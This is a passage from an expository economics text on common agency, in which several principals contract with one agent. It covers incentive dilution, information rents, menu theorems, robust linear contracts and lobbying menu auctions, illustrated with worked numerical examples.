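- its expected cost is a convex function of the probabilities that the action produces, and
- the agent can produce any mixture of the probability distributions available to him.

They knew of no general assumption about the agent that would guarantee the second condition. A single principal could satisfy it by choosing among contracts at random before making an offer, but their theorems do not cover random offers. They also doubted that the third condition would usually hold. They found no general proof that an equilibrium exists, but they also found no example where one fails to exist.

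### Two remedies that depend on keeping the principals away from the agent

Bernheim and Whinston suggested two institutions that would restore the cooperative outcome without requiring the principals to cooperate.

The first is a "principals' principal", a risk-neutral outsider who pays the principals according to the outcome and does not deal with the agent. Bengt Holmström proposed a similar role for teams of agents in 1982. The outsider pays principal i the value of the outcome to the other principals, v − v_i, minus (n − 1)/n of the cooperative contract t*, and charges her a fixed fee. If each of the other principals offers the agent t*/n, principal i then wants to maximise the expected value of v − t, just as cooperating principals would.

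If two professors each value a unit of output at 1/2, the outsider pays each of them 1/2 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6 per unit. Each professor then values a unit at 2/3, and the formula for the total slope gives (4/3)/2 = 2/3, the cooperative slope.

The second institution is a risk-neutral intermediary, such as a staffing firm that employs the assistant. The professors make their offers to the firm, and only the firm makes an offer to the assistant. Because the firm is risk-neutral, Theorem 2 applies to it, and each professor can pay it her full value of the output minus a fixed fee. The firm then receives 1 for each unit of output, which is the total value to both professors, so it chooses the same slope as a single employer, 2/3. Welfare rises from 0.3125 to 0.333 but stays below 0.5, because the firm cannot see the assistant's effort either.

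Both remedies fail if the outsider can also offer the assistant a contract. He pays out 1/3 in total for every unit of output, so he wants the assistant to produce less. The parties' values still add up to 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, but there are now three parties instead of two. The total slope is therefore 1/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.4, lower than the 0.5 that the professors would achieve without him.

The result is the same if the professors can contract directly with the assistant. Once they have sold the staffing firm their stake in the output, they lose nothing when he works less, and each can profit by selling him insurance. Each professor then offers a slope of −0.2, the firm offers 0.8, and the total is again 0.4. Lemma 1 implies this, because side payments among parties who can all contract with the agent do not change the outcome. One of the original principals could take the outsider's role,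 but only if she gave up her own contract with the agent.

### Weak incentives in government

Public agencies often answer to a legislature, a president, the courts and the public at the same time. *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (Dixit, 1997) uses common agency to explain why public bodies reward results less strongly than private firms do. Lefebvre and Martimort credit Dixit's 1996 work with showing, in a political setting, that a risk-averse agent's rewards fall short of the value the principals place on the results.

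The principals of a public agency usually care about different results. *Incentives for Effort* models this with two principals and two independent tasks, where each principal values the output of only one task but can see both. With the numbers used above, and a value of 1 for a unit of either output, each principal pays 0.75 per unit for the task she cares about, which is more than the 0.667 they would pay if they cooperated. But each also charges the agent 0.25 per unit for the other task, so he receives a total of only 0.5 per unit for either task.

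A principal profits from the penalty even if she has nothing against the other task. In the example it brings her 0.125 on average, and she can compensate the agent for the less attractive job with 0.078 of fixed pay, partly because he now bears less risk. The other principal bears the loss in output. With ten principals and ten tasks, each principal would pay 0.917 for her own task and the nine others would each deduct 0.083, leaving the agent with 0.167. An agency could therefore face weak incentives overall even if each principal rewarded her own goal generously.

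If each principal could observe only her own task, or if a rule stopped her from basing payments on the others' tasks, the total reward would return to the cooperative level of 0.667. In the example of the two governments, by contrast, both cared about the same outcome, and hiding it from one of them led to an inefficient choice. A rule against basing payments on others' tasks is hard to enforce in politics, because principals can easily learn about each other's goals. *Incentives in Common Agency* explores another approach, contingent monitoring, in which the agent's results determine how closely the principals monitor him. If his aversion to risk falls fast enough as he becomes richer, the principals would coordinate their rewards, and success at one task would make effort on the others more worthwhile to him.

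Common agency is only one possible reason for weak incentives in government. Public goals are often hard to measure, and an agency may have no comparable organisation to judge it against. *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (Dixit, 2002), a later review, compares the theory with case studies and empirical work.

### Insurers who pay the same doctors

Health insurance is a natural place to look for these effects, because American doctors and hospitals usually treat patients from several insurers. If one insurer pays a practice to coordinate care better, the other insurers' patients benefit too. Frandsen, Powell and Rebitzer (2017) modelled this situation in *Sticking Points* to explain why most private insurers relied on fee-for-service contracts, which pay for each treatment and give doctors no share of any savings.

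The agent in their model is risk-neutral and protected by limited liability. Suppose a success, such as meeting a cost target, is worth 1/2 to each of two insurers, and the practice chooses the probability of success a at a cost of a²/2. As in the previous section, a single insurer that received the whole benefit would offer a bonus of 1/2, while two separate insurers would offer a total of 1/3. Free-riding therefore lowers the bonus but does not explain why so many insurers offered none.

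Frandsen and colleagues add a fixed cost, such as the price of an electronic records system. If the system costs 0.18, the practice buys it only if the bonuses add up to at least 0.6. If two insurers offer 0.3 each, the probability of success is 0.6 and each insurer gains 0.12. But if each expects the other to offer nothing, it would have to promise the full 0.6 for a benefit worth 0.5 to it, so both stay with fee-for-service. Frandsen and colleagues call this kind of equilibrium a sticking point. The insurers are worse off in it than in the better equilibrium, and no one is better off.

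The field evidence is indirect. Frandsen and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Gaynor, Rebitzer and Taylor of a health maintenance organisation (an insurer that manages its members' care) that gave doctors a share of any savings. Medical spending was an estimated 5 per cent lower than it would have been without the incentives, with no apparent decline in quality. This suggests that such incentives would be worth having where they are missing. But the study covered only one insurer's scheme, so it does not measure how much incentives weaken as more insurers share the same doctors.

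The model also predicts that doctors will have less reason to form large practices, since a shared records system is most useful within one organisation. In 1998, 29 per cent of American doctors worked alone and only 19 per cent in practices of 50 or more. By 2010 the share working alone had fallen to 18 per cent. The small practices fit the prediction, but Frandsen and colleagues also mention doctors' long-standing reluctance to give up professional autonomy as a cause.

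A change in one large insurer's contracts would provide a sharper test. Under the Affordable Care Act, Medicare, the federal insurer mainly for older people, began to share savings with groups of hospitals and doctors called Accountable Care Organizations. If free-riding is the only problem, private insurers should respond by cutting their own bonuses. In the example without a fixed cost, a Medicare bonus of 0.1 would lead the two insurers to cut their combined bonus from 0.333 to 0.267. If private insurers are instead at a sticking point where none offers a bonus, a large enough Medicare bonus should lead one to start. Any Medicare bonus above 0.1 would make it profitable for one insurer to offer the rest of the 0.6 alone.

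## Several funders and a supplier who alone knows its cost

The professors in the previous section knew what effort cost their assistant but could not see how hard he worked. In many public services, by contrast, several funders can measure what a supplier delivers, but only the supplier knows what a unit costs. Economists call this private information the agent's type.

Suppose n funders pay for a public good. The supplier delivers a quantity x at a cost of θ per unit. Funder i values that quantity at v_i(x) and offers a payment schedule t_i(x), and v and t again stand for the sums over all funders. The funders know one another's values and the distribution of θ, but only the supplier knows θ itself. F(θ) is the share of possible suppliers whose unit cost is θ or less, and f(θ) is the density at θ. Agency is intrinsic, so the supplier either accepts every schedule or closes.

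If the funders knew θ, they could order the quantity at which one more unit is worth what it costs, v′(x) = θ, and pay the supplier no more than its cost. When they do not know θ, a low-cost supplier can pretend to have a high cost, so they must leave it a profit, called an information rent. Let U(θ) be this profit, the highest value of t(x) − θx that the supplier can reach. A small fall in θ saves the supplier that amount on each of its x units, so U(θ) rises at rate x as θ falls. If the supplier with the highest possible cost just breaks even, U(θ) is the integral of x over unit costs from θ up to that highest cost.

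Buying more from a supplier with cost θ raises the profit of every supplier with a lower cost. There are F(θ) of those for every f(θ) suppliers at θ, so each extra unit bought at θ adds F(θ)/f(θ) to suppliers' total profit. Cooperating funders count this as part of the unit's cost and buy until v′(x) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ).

### Each funder counts the whole rent

Like each of the professors, a funder who acts alone collects what the others pay and bears the whole expense, which here is the supplier's cost and its rent. If the schedules are smooth, she stops where

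v_i′(x) + t_(−i)′(x) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ).

The supplier, for its part, produces until one more unit earns exactly θ, so the marginal payments add up to θ. Subtracting the others' share gives

t_i′(x) = v_i′(x) − F(θ)/f(θ).

Each funder offers her own marginal value minus the whole marginal rent, just as each professor deducted the whole marginal cost of risk. When we add up the n offers, the rent comes off n times:

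v′(x) = θ + n·F(θ)/f(θ).

Martimort and colleagues derived this smooth equilibrium. It requires that F/f not fall as θ rises, so that suppliers with higher costs produce less.

Let θ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(θ)/f(θ) = θ, and let the total marginal value be 3 − x.

| | Quantity | Quantity at θ = 0.5 | Supplier's profit at θ = 0.5 | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders know θ | 3 − θ | 2.5 | 0 | 3.167 |
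| Funders cooperate | 3 − 2θ | 2.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Two separate funders | 3 − 3θ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 2.5 |

The funders and the supplier are both worse off when the funders act separately. Averaged over all values of θ, the funders' joint payoff falls from 2.167 to 2.0 and the supplier's profit from 0.833 to 0.5. If we divide the same total value among more funders, a supplier with a cost of 0.5 produces 1 with three funders, 0.5 with four and nothing with five.

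Martimort and Stole (2015), in *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information*, compare the distortion to that in a supply chain where each firm adds its own mark-up, and stress that it comes only from the supplier's private information. If θ were known to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, F/f at 0.5 would be only 0.05, and two funders would get 2.4 units. In the classic model of voluntary giving, where each donor contributes a fixed amount, too little is provided even when everyone has full information. Schedules that reward each extra unit remove that cause of underprovision.

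### Funders whom the supplier can turn down

Under intrinsic agency, only the total value matters, not how it is divided. The division also matters when the supplier may refuse individual funders, because no funder can then charge the supplier for producing more.

Suppose the funders' values per unit are constant at 2.8 and 0.2, and the supplier bears a known extra cost of x²/2 on top of θx. Marginal welfare is then 3 − x − θ, as before. At θ = 0.5 the second funder would like to offer 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 per unit. Under intrinsic agency she can, and the quantity is 1.5. Under delegated agency the supplier would reject her schedule, so she offers nothing. The first funder offers 2.3 per unit, and the supplier produces until θ + x = 2.3, so the quantity is 1.8.

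Here the right to refuse brings the quantity closer to the first best, whereas it moved the risk-averse assistant's effort further away. The right makes no difference if each funder values a unit at 1.5, because neither then wants to charge the supplier at any value of θ. Martimort and Stole proved more generally that making the funders more unequal, with their total value fixed, never lowers the quantity and raises it for some suppliers. They connect this to an argument they credit to Olson and Stigler, that a group with a few large stakeholders has more influence than a group of equals.

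### Gaps and floors in the schedules

The smooth equilibrium is one of many. Adding up the funders' objectives, as Bernheim and Whinston did for Lemma 1, shows that an equilibrium must maximise the average of

v(x) − θx − n·U(θ) + (n − 1)[t(x) − θx].

The last term has no effect at the margin when t is smooth, because the supplier has already chosen x to maximise that term, but it does have one when t has breaks.

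Suppose both funders in the table add a prohibitive charge for any quantity between 1 and 2. Neither gains by dropping her charge, because the other's would still apply. Suppliers with costs from 1/3 to 1/2 then produce 2, those with costs from 1/2 to 2/3 produce 1, and the rest produce what they did before. Average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.477, and neither the funders nor the supplier gains. Martimort and colleagues showed that in every equilibrium, the quantity equals the smooth equilibrium quantity wherever it varies continuously with cost, and elsewhere it is flat or jumps.

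A gap at the bottom of the quantity range can help the funders. If the total marginal value is 6 − x instead of 3 − x, two separate funders get 3 units from the highest-cost supplier in the smooth equilibrium, although they would choose 4 if they cooperated. If both instead charge prohibitively for any positive quantity below 4.5, every supplier with a cost above 0.5 produces exactly 4.5. The funders' joint payoff then rises from 12.5 to 12.625, compared with 12.667 under cooperation.

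Martimort and colleagues found that the funders' best equilibrium has a floor like this for many common distributions of cost. But a floor can hold in equilibrium only if no funder would gain by cutting her payments to every supplier and letting those with the highest costs close. When the marginal value is 3 − x, no floor meets this condition.

### Why the agent cannot simply report his type

With one principal, economists usually use the revelation principle to avoid searching through every possible contract. The principal can match the result of any contract by asking the agent for his type and giving him an incentive to answer truthfully. This no longer works with several principals, because the agent's preferences over one principal's options also depend on what the others have offered him.

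*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives an example in which the agent has no private information. Each principal controls one decision, which can be A, B or C. The entries are the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent.

| | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B | Principal 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1: A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
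| Principal 1: B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Principal 1: C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium both principals let the agent choose between B and C, and he chooses B from each. If principal 2 offered A instead, hoping for a payoff of 2, the agent would switch to C with principal 1, and principal 2 would get −1. The agent doesn't choose C in equilibrium, but principal 1 has to offer it to keep principal 2 from deviating. Since the agent has only one possible type, a contract that depends only on the type he reports can contain only one option. With such contracts, principal 1 would have to offer B alone, and principal 2 would then offer A.

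According to Martimort and Stole, unused options are the most common difficulty, but there are two others. One principal may profit by inducing the agent to lie to another, and an agent who chooses at random can correlate his dealings with different principals in a way that truthful reports cannot reproduce.

One response is to have the agent report the other principals' contracts as well as his type. But principal 1's contract may then depend on principal 2's, which may depend on principal 1's, and so on without end. Epstein and Peters proved in 1999 that some language can describe all such contracts, but its complexity has kept it out of applied work (Pavan and Calzolari 2010).

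### The menu theorem

The usual solution is to drop the reports. Under any contract, each message the agent might send leads to some result, such as a quantity and a payment. The principal can instead offer these results as a menu and let the agent choose. Peters (1999), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, and Martimort and Stole independently proved that menus can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of games with more elaborate contracts. Peters also showed that an equilibrium in menus can remain an equilibrium when the principals can use more complicated contracts.

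The funders' schedules are menus of this kind, since each lists a payment for every quantity. The revelation principle still applies to each principal's problem taken separately. Once we fix the other principals' menus, she faces an ordinary problem with one agent and can solve it as though he reported his type to her. We used this to derive the smooth equilibrium, where we treated each funder as choosing the quantity and profit of every type of supplier.

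Pavan and Calzolari point out that the theorem does not tell us which menus to consider or what the agent will choose from them. In their alternative, the agent tells each principal his type and which contracts he is choosing from the other principals, but not which options he turned down. This covers equilibria without randomisation in which his choice from one menu does not depend on the options he rejected elsewhere. In the example above, he would tell principal 1 that he was taking A from principal 2, and she would respond with C.

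### Substitutes, complements and unused options

Options that the supplier never chooses can support a wide range of outcomes. In *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria*, Martimort and Stole (2001) considered two retailers who buy from one manufacturer and sell in the same market. Each pays only for her own purchases, and everyone knows the manufacturer's costs. Suppose the retail price is 60 minus the total quantity Q, and production costs Q²/2. Retailers who cooperated would buy 10 units each. If each could offer only a single quantity and payment, they would buy 12 each, the usual result of competition in quantities. If each can offer a full schedule of payments for different quantities, any amount from 12 each up to the competitive level of 15 each can be an equilibrium.

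The manufacturer's reaction to a smaller order explains the range. In this example the two retailers' orders are substitutes for the manufacturer, because producing less for one lowers the cost of producing more for the other. If the first retailer cuts her order, the manufacturer sells more to the second under options it would otherwise have left unused. The retail price then rises less than the first retailer hoped, so she has less reason to cut. If the orders are instead complements, the second retailer's purchases fall too, so restricting output becomes more attractive and the equilibria lie between the cooperative quantity and the quantity that would result from single offers.

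Private information narrows the range of equilibria. When the manufacturer's cost can take many values, some types will choose options that previously served only as threats, so a retailer must consider what those options would cost her. Martimort and Stole's revised version (2003) also covers delegated agency with known costs. If each retailer can make only a single offer, then in any equilibrium without randomisation they compete for exclusive supply until neither makes a profit. They can share the market if they are able to offer full schedules.

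Whether the goods are substitutes or complements also affects how many agents take part. Martimort and Stole compared intrinsic and delegated agency using an example with two sellers, and the pattern in that example also holds when the goods are only imperfect substitutes or complements.

### Solving for one principal at a time

The menu theorem leaves a practical problem because each principal's best menu depends on all the others. Feng addresses it for principals who control separate decisions and do not care directly about one another's. For each option that principal i might offer, Feng finds the most the agent could get by combining it with his best choices from the other menus. Treating that amount as the agent's utility from the option turns principal i's problem into an ordinary single-principal problem, to which the revelation principle applies. A set of menus is a candidate equilibrium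 if each menu solves its principal's problem.

The agent may be indifferent between several combinations, so one check remains. A single principal can assume that he breaks ties in her favour, but two principals may need him to break the same tie in opposite ways. In Feng's example, one type of agent is indifferent between two combinations, each of which gives one principal the result she planned for and the other a worse one. If that type has probability above 4/5, the two menus cannot form an equilibrium, because however he breaks the tie, at least one principal would rather withdraw an option. The problem does not arise if the agent is never indifferent, or if all but one of the principals offer a single option.

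If the agent is never indifferent, the method finds only equilibria in which every option on every menu is chosen by some type, so it misses those that depend on unused options. It also does not replace the adding-up argument for the funders, who all pay for the same quantity.

Feng applies it to two principals who each make a decision and an agent who cares only about the sum of those decisions. In some equilibria, one principal offers a short list of regimes and the other gives the agent full discretion within each. Feng compares this to a federal regulator that sets a broad regime while state agencies adapt the details.

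## Principals who do not know what the agent can do: linear contracts

The funders in the previous section did not know their supplier's cost, but they knew which costs were possible and how likely each one was. An investor who backs a manager in an unfamiliar business may not know what the manager can do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a single principal in this position. She knows some of the agent's actions, suspects there are others, and has no idea how likely they are. She therefore judges each contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected payoff it could give her across all the other actions the agent might have.

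A linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the value he produces, can guarantee the principal a minimum profit even if she does not know all the actions he can take. Suppose his share is a third and she knows of an action that would bring him 400 after his costs. He will take a different action only if it also brings him at least 400 after costs, so his pay will be at least 400. She keeps twice what he is paid, so she can count on at least 800. Carroll proved that the best linear contract has the highest guarantee of all contracts under limited liability.

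The earlier example from Dütting and colleagues, with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, shows how much the principal can give up through this caution. The best contract there pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise. If the agent has only the listed actions, he gets 0.5 on average and the principal gets 3.5. But he might also have an action that costs him almost nothing and yields 7 slightly more than one time in six, and 0 otherwise. He would take it, and she would get only about 0.67. The best linear contract gives him 57.7 per cent of the value and guarantees her 1.07 whatever other actions he has. If he has only the listed ones, though, she gets 2.54 instead of 3.5.

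If the principal knows an action with expected value E_a[v] and cost c(a), the best share to offer is √(c(a)/E_a[v]), and the guarantee is (√E_a[v] − √c(a))². If she knows several actions, she bases the share on the one that gives the highest guarantee.

### The best reply to other principals' offers

*Robust Contracts in Common Agency* (Marku, Ocampo and Tondji, 2022) extended this model to several principals. In its main example, two investors finance separate projects that one manager runs, and v_i(o) is the value of investor i's project. Everyone is risk-neutral and sees the results of both projects. Each investor knows some of the manager's possible actions and correctly predicts the other's contract. Limited liability applies to the manager's total pay, so he may pay one investor with the other's money but never with his own.

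Their main theorem holds for any offers the other investor makes, however complicated. The argument follows Carroll's. Let U be the most the manager can gain from the actions that investor i knows, given all the offers.

1. The manager can always get U, so any action he chooses must pay him at least U on average.
2. An unknown action could produce any mix of outcomes at almost no cost. Investor i's guarantee is therefore her lowest average payoff over all the mixes that pay him at least U.
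3. Plot each outcome as a point, with the manager's total pay t(o) on the horizontal axis and investor i's net payoff on the vertical axis. The possible averages fill the area between the points. The worst mix lies on the edge of this area, and a straight line touches the edge there without crossing it. For some k and some positive λ, then, v_i(o) − t_i(o) ≥ k + λt(o) in every outcome, and her guarantee is k + λU.
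4. She can now change her offer so that every outcome lies on the line. This never lowers the manager's pay in any outcome, so U does not fall, and neither does her guarantee.

With b = 1/(1 + λ), the new offer is

t_i(o) = b·v_i(o) − (1 − b)·t_(−i)(o) − bk.

Investor i adds the other investor's payments to the value of her own project and leaves the manager with a fraction b of the total, plus or minus a fixed amount. She therefore takes back a fraction 1 − b of the other investor's payments, whereas the principals in Bernheim and Whinston's model cancel the other offers completely.

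### Shares of total output

When both investors reply in this way, each one's net payoff rises in proportion to the manager's pay. Since the three incomes add up to v, each person receives a fixed share of the total value of both projects, apart from fixed transfers between the investors. Let h_i be the share that investor i keeps and α = 1 − h_1 − h_2 the manager's share. Marku and colleagues showed that the contracts are

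t_i(o) = (1 − h_i)v_i(o) − h_i·v_j(o),

where j is the other investor. Leaving out the transfers, which cancel, investor i's guarantee is h_i(E_a[v] − c(a)/α), where a is the known action that the manager would choose. A larger h_i gives her more of the value but weakens his incentive. For a given action, she balances the two when

α² = (1 − h_j)·c(a)/E_a[v].

Suppose both investors know one productive action, which yields an expected total of 100 and costs the manager 12.25, and he can also do nothing at no cost. The condition is α² = 0.1225(1 − h_j), which gives h_1 = h_2 = 0.36 and α = 0.28. If the first project yields 50 and the second yields nothing, investor 1 pays the manager 32. The manager passes 18 to investor 2 and keeps 14. Each investor nets 18, so neither cares which project the manager favours.

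Each investor is guaranteed 0.36 × (100 − 12.25/0.28) = 20.25. In the worst case, the manager has an almost free action that produces only 56.25 on average and earns him 15.75, as much as the known action would. If the known action is the only productive one, each investor gets 36.

The same formula describes two governments that each tax a multinational firm's worldwide profit at a flat rate, after deducting the tax the firm pays abroad. At the example's rate of 56.25 per cent, each government collects 0.5625 × (100 − 36) = 36 on a profit of 100. Marku and colleagues point out that a 2011 bill in the US Senate proposed this kind of tax.

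An equilibrium always exists if the investors know the same actions, whereas Bernheim and Whinston needed strong conditions to prove existence with more than two actions. *Robustness and Games with Linear Best Replies* (Marku 2019), a doctoral thesis containing an early version of the work, compares the game to firms that compete by choosing quantities. Each investor's share h_i is like a quantity, and the guaranteed value per share, G(h_1 + h_2), is like a price that falls as the total quantity rises. Investor 1 wants to maximise h_1·G. Multiplying this by h_2, which she cannot control, does not change which share she prefers, and the same is true for investor 2 with the roles reversed. Any pair of positive shares that maximises h_1·h_2·G is therefore an equilibrium, and such a pair exists whenever some known action is worth more than it costs.

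### What competition costs

Cooperating investors would offer the manager √0.1225 = 35 per cent of the total and have a joint guarantee of 42.25. If they split the other 65 per cent equally, each has a guarantee of 21.1. Competing investors would not keep to this arrangement, because either could raise her own guarantee to 22.2 by increasing her share from 32.5 to 38.7 per cent, which would lower the other's guarantee to 18.7.

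The model extends to more than two principals. The table divides the same total value among more and more investors. The last column is the sum of all the guarantees, including what the manager can get from the known action.

| Investors | Manager's share | Investors' joint guarantee | Total guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number who cooperate | 0.35 | 42.25 | 65 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 40.5 | 56.25 |
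| 4 | 0.227 | 35.6 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

The actual loss of welfare depends on what else the manager can do. If he has only the known action, he takes it in every row of the table, and welfare is 87.75. Suppose he also has an easier action that yields 60 and costs him 0.25. With a share of 0.35, he still prefers the known action, which gives him 22.75 instead of 20.75. With a share of 0.28, he prefers the easier one, which gives him 16.55 instead of 15.75, and welfare falls to 59.75. Marku and colleagues proved that welfare is at least as high under cooperation as under competition for every set of actions the manager might have, not only in the worst case.

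The comparison reverses if no investor may charge the manager, even when the other is paying him. Each investor then has to pay him a fixed sum in advance to cover the deductions for the other project. The contracts become

t_i(o) = (1 − h_i)v_i(o) + h_i(m_j − v_j(o)),

where m_j is the most the other project can yield. A larger share now costs an investor a larger fixed payment, so she keeps less. If each project can yield at most 60, the manager's share rises to 0.475 and the total guarantee to 74.2. He gains more than the whole increase. What he can get from the known action rises from 15.75 to 66.8, while each investor's guarantee falls from 20.25 to 3.7. An equilibrium is also harder to establish under this rule. Marku and colleagues prove that one exists if the projects have the same maximum, as they do here, or if the manager's costs rise steeply enough.

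### When principals know only the averages

Principals may know everything the agent can do but not how likely each outcome is. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) covers a single principal who knows the cost and expected value of every action but nothing else about the probabilities. Among contracts with limited liability, a linear contract again has the best worst case. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* extends this to several tasks and several principals. It proves that for any set of contracts the principals might offer, some set of affine contracts leaves every principal at least as well off in her worst case. An affine contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant rate for each unit of each measured result.

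Suppose output can be 0, 5 or 10, and an action with average output a costs the agent a²/10. One principal values each unit at 1 and offers a bonus of 5 if output reaches 10. The other values each unit at 0.8 and offers a bonus of 3. If output is always either 0 or 10, the agent expects to earn 0.8a in bonuses, so he chooses a = 4. Suppose instead that actions with an average of 5 or less never produce more than 5, and actions with a higher average produce either 5 or 10. The agent can then earn a bonus only by choosing an average above 5, and any such action costs him more than he expects to earn, so he does nothing. If the principals instead pay 0.5 and 0.3 per unit, the agent's expected pay depends only on average output. He chooses a = 4 in either case, and each principal nets 2 on average.

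The general proof starts from the sum of the principals' payments and takes an affine contract that is never below this sum and equals it at a few outcomes, here 0 and 10. Some mix of these outcomes has the same average as the action the agent chooses under the affine contract. There are few enough of them that each principal's share of the affine contract can match her original payment at each. If only these outcomes occur, the agent does the same under both sets of contracts, and every principal pays the same. For a given average result, the affine payoffs do not depend on the probabilities of the outcomes, and the worst case of the original contracts can be no better than this case.

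Like the main model of Marku and colleagues, the proof applies limited liability only to the agent's total pay.

The theorem does not show that an equilibrium exists, because a principal may want to depart from the improved contracts. In the example, the first principal would gain by cutting her rate from 0.5 to 0.35. Her payoff would rise from 2 to 2.11, and the other's would fall to 1.63. The paper proves existence separately for cases where multiplying all efforts by a constant multiplies the agent's cost by a fixed power k of that constant. With one task, and with u_i(a) for principal i's expected benefit, the equilibrium action satisfies

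[n(k − 1) + 1]·c′(a) = Σ_i u_i′(a).

Here k = 2 and n = 2, so 3 × a/5 = 1.8 and a = 3. The principals pay 0.4 and 0.2 per unit, and each nets 1.8 overall. If they cooperated, they would pay a combined 0.9 per unit for an effort of 4.5, while the first-best effort is 9. Equilibrium welfare is 4.5, five-ninths of the first-best 8.1. Such an equilibrium can be found with a single concave maximisation, although contracts that pool many jobs can be much harder to compute.

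### Simplicity and its assumptions

Here linear contracts follow from the principals' caution, whereas they were assumed in the example of the professors and their risk-averse assistant. Linearity reduces each offer to a share and a fixed transfer. It also makes limited liability tractable, though Marku and colleagues consider it intractable in most hidden-action models with several principals.

These principals are extremely cautious, since each has to allow for actions that cost the agent almost nothing and would hurt her as much as possible. Marku and colleagues also consider principals who know a minimum cost for each level of expected output. Linear revenue sharing is still a best reply in that case, but the solutions are less explicit.

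The principals also know every rival offer exactly, which is an odd assumption. Marku defends it with the example of lobbyists who know each other well but are unsure what a newly elected politician wants. In finance, disclosure laws can also keep principals informed about one another.

Every principal must also see the results of all the projects. Marku and colleagues found that if each can base her payments only on her own project, she should give the agent a share of that project's output. They compare this to home sellers, who pay an estate agent a percentage of their own sale price and do not penalise him for selling other houses.

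A cautious principal might do better still by choosing her contract at random. In the single-principal model, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* that the gain over the best single contract can be arbitrarily large. Randomising helps only if the agent's possible actions do not depend on which contract she draws. The best lottery uses only linear contracts, with shares that vary over a continuous range. In Marku and colleagues' equilibria, each principal offers one definite contract rather than a lottery.

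## Lobbies bidding for one public decision: efficient and inefficient equilibria

The investors in the previous section could not see what their manager did and could pay only for results. A lobby can often pay for the decision itself, because anyone can see whether a government has passed a bill, granted a licence or raised a tariff. It can offer a separate sum for each decision the government might take. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) calls this kind of contest a menu auction. Its examples include builders bidding for parts of a public construction project, parents promising a university a donation if it admits their child, and firms paying officials kickbacks for contracts.

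The lobbies are the principals and a politician is the agent. Since the decision a is visible, we can write values and payments as functions of it, v_i(a) and t_i(a). Each lobby offers a payment t_i(a) ≥ 0 for every possible decision. The politician takes the decision with the highest Σ_i t_i(a) − c(a), and each lobby pays what it offered for that decision, so these are pay-your-bid contracts. The lobbies know one another's values. If they cooperated, they would always reach the first best, so any loss of welfare comes from their failure to coordinate.

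### Two firms and two licences

We can recast Bernheim and Whinston's opening example as a lobbying problem. A ministry has two licences to grant and no preference about who gets them. Firm A values licence 1 at 6, licence 2 at 5 and the pair at 8. Firm B values licence 1 at 5, licence 2 at 6 and the pair at 7. Welfare is highest, at 12, if A gets licence 1 and B gets licence 2. Each firm may make separate offers for licence 1, licence 2 and the pair. The game has many equilibria, including these three.

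| | Offers for the pair only | Cautious offers | Truthful offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A offers for licence 1, licence 2, the pair | 0, 0, 7 | 2, 3, 6 | 1, 0, 3 |
| B offers for licence 1, licence 2, the pair | 0, 0, 7 | 3, 2, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Result | A gets both | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| A nets | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B nets | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ministry receives | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Welfare | 8 | 10 | 12 |

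In the first equilibrium, neither firm bids for a single licence because the other does not. If A wanted only licence 1, it would have to match the 7 that B offers for the pair, but licence 1 is worth only 6 to it. In the second, both firms bid on everything but end up with the wrong licences. To win licence 1 instead, A would need to offer 4, because the ministry already collects 6 and B offers only 2 for licence 2. A would then net 2, the same as it nets in this equilibrium.

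Bernheim and Whinston doubted that a little uncertainty would remove these inefficient equilibria, because a firm has no reason to make a serious offer for one licence alone if its rival never makes a serious offer for the other.

### Truthful offers

The third equilibrium has a property that the other two lack. A's offers differ across the possible results exactly as its values do, except that it cannot offer less than zero. If a lobby nets u_i from the decision the politician takes, its truthful offer for any decision a is

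t_i(a) = max(0, v_i(a) − u_i).

Firm A nets 5, so it offers 6 − 5 = 1 for licence 1, 5 − 5 = 0 for licence 2 and 8 − 5 = 3 for the pair. A truthful offer can be far below the lobby's value for a decision, and reflects only how much more the lobby values one decision than another.

A lobby never loses by making truthful offers. It can replace any best reply to the other lobbies' offers with the truthful offers that pay the same for the decision the politician takes. If he still takes that decision, the lobby nets the same as before. If he switches, it must be to a decision for which the lobby's offer went up, and the formula gives the lobby the same net payoff, u_i, from every such decision.

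Truthful offers by one firm can also undo an inefficient equilibrium. In the first column A nets 1, so its truthful offers are 5 for licence 1, 4 for licence 2 and 7 for the pair. A gains nothing by switching to these offers if B does not react. But B can now win licence 2 by offering just over 2, because that plus A's 5 for licence 1 exceeds A's 7 for the pair. B then nets almost 4.

When all the lobbies make truthful offers, the politician takes an efficient decision. Suppose he took decision a, although a* would give higher welfare. Each lobby's offer for a* minus its offer for a is at least the difference in value to that lobby, and can be larger because offers cannot be negative. The politician's income minus his own cost would therefore be higher under a* by at least the gain in welfare, so he would have taken a*. Bernheim and Whinston also proved that a truthful equilibrium always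 exists.

They also showed that no group of lobbies can net more in total than the highest total welfare of all the parties minus the highest total welfare that the politician and the remaining lobbies could reach without the group. In a truthful equilibrium, every lobby belongs to at least one group that gets this maximum. With two lobbies and a politician who has no preferences, the payoffs are unique. Firm A gets 12 − 7 = 5 and B gets 12 − 8 = 4. Lefebvre and Martimort's division for a firm that may refuse one of two governments follows the same rule.

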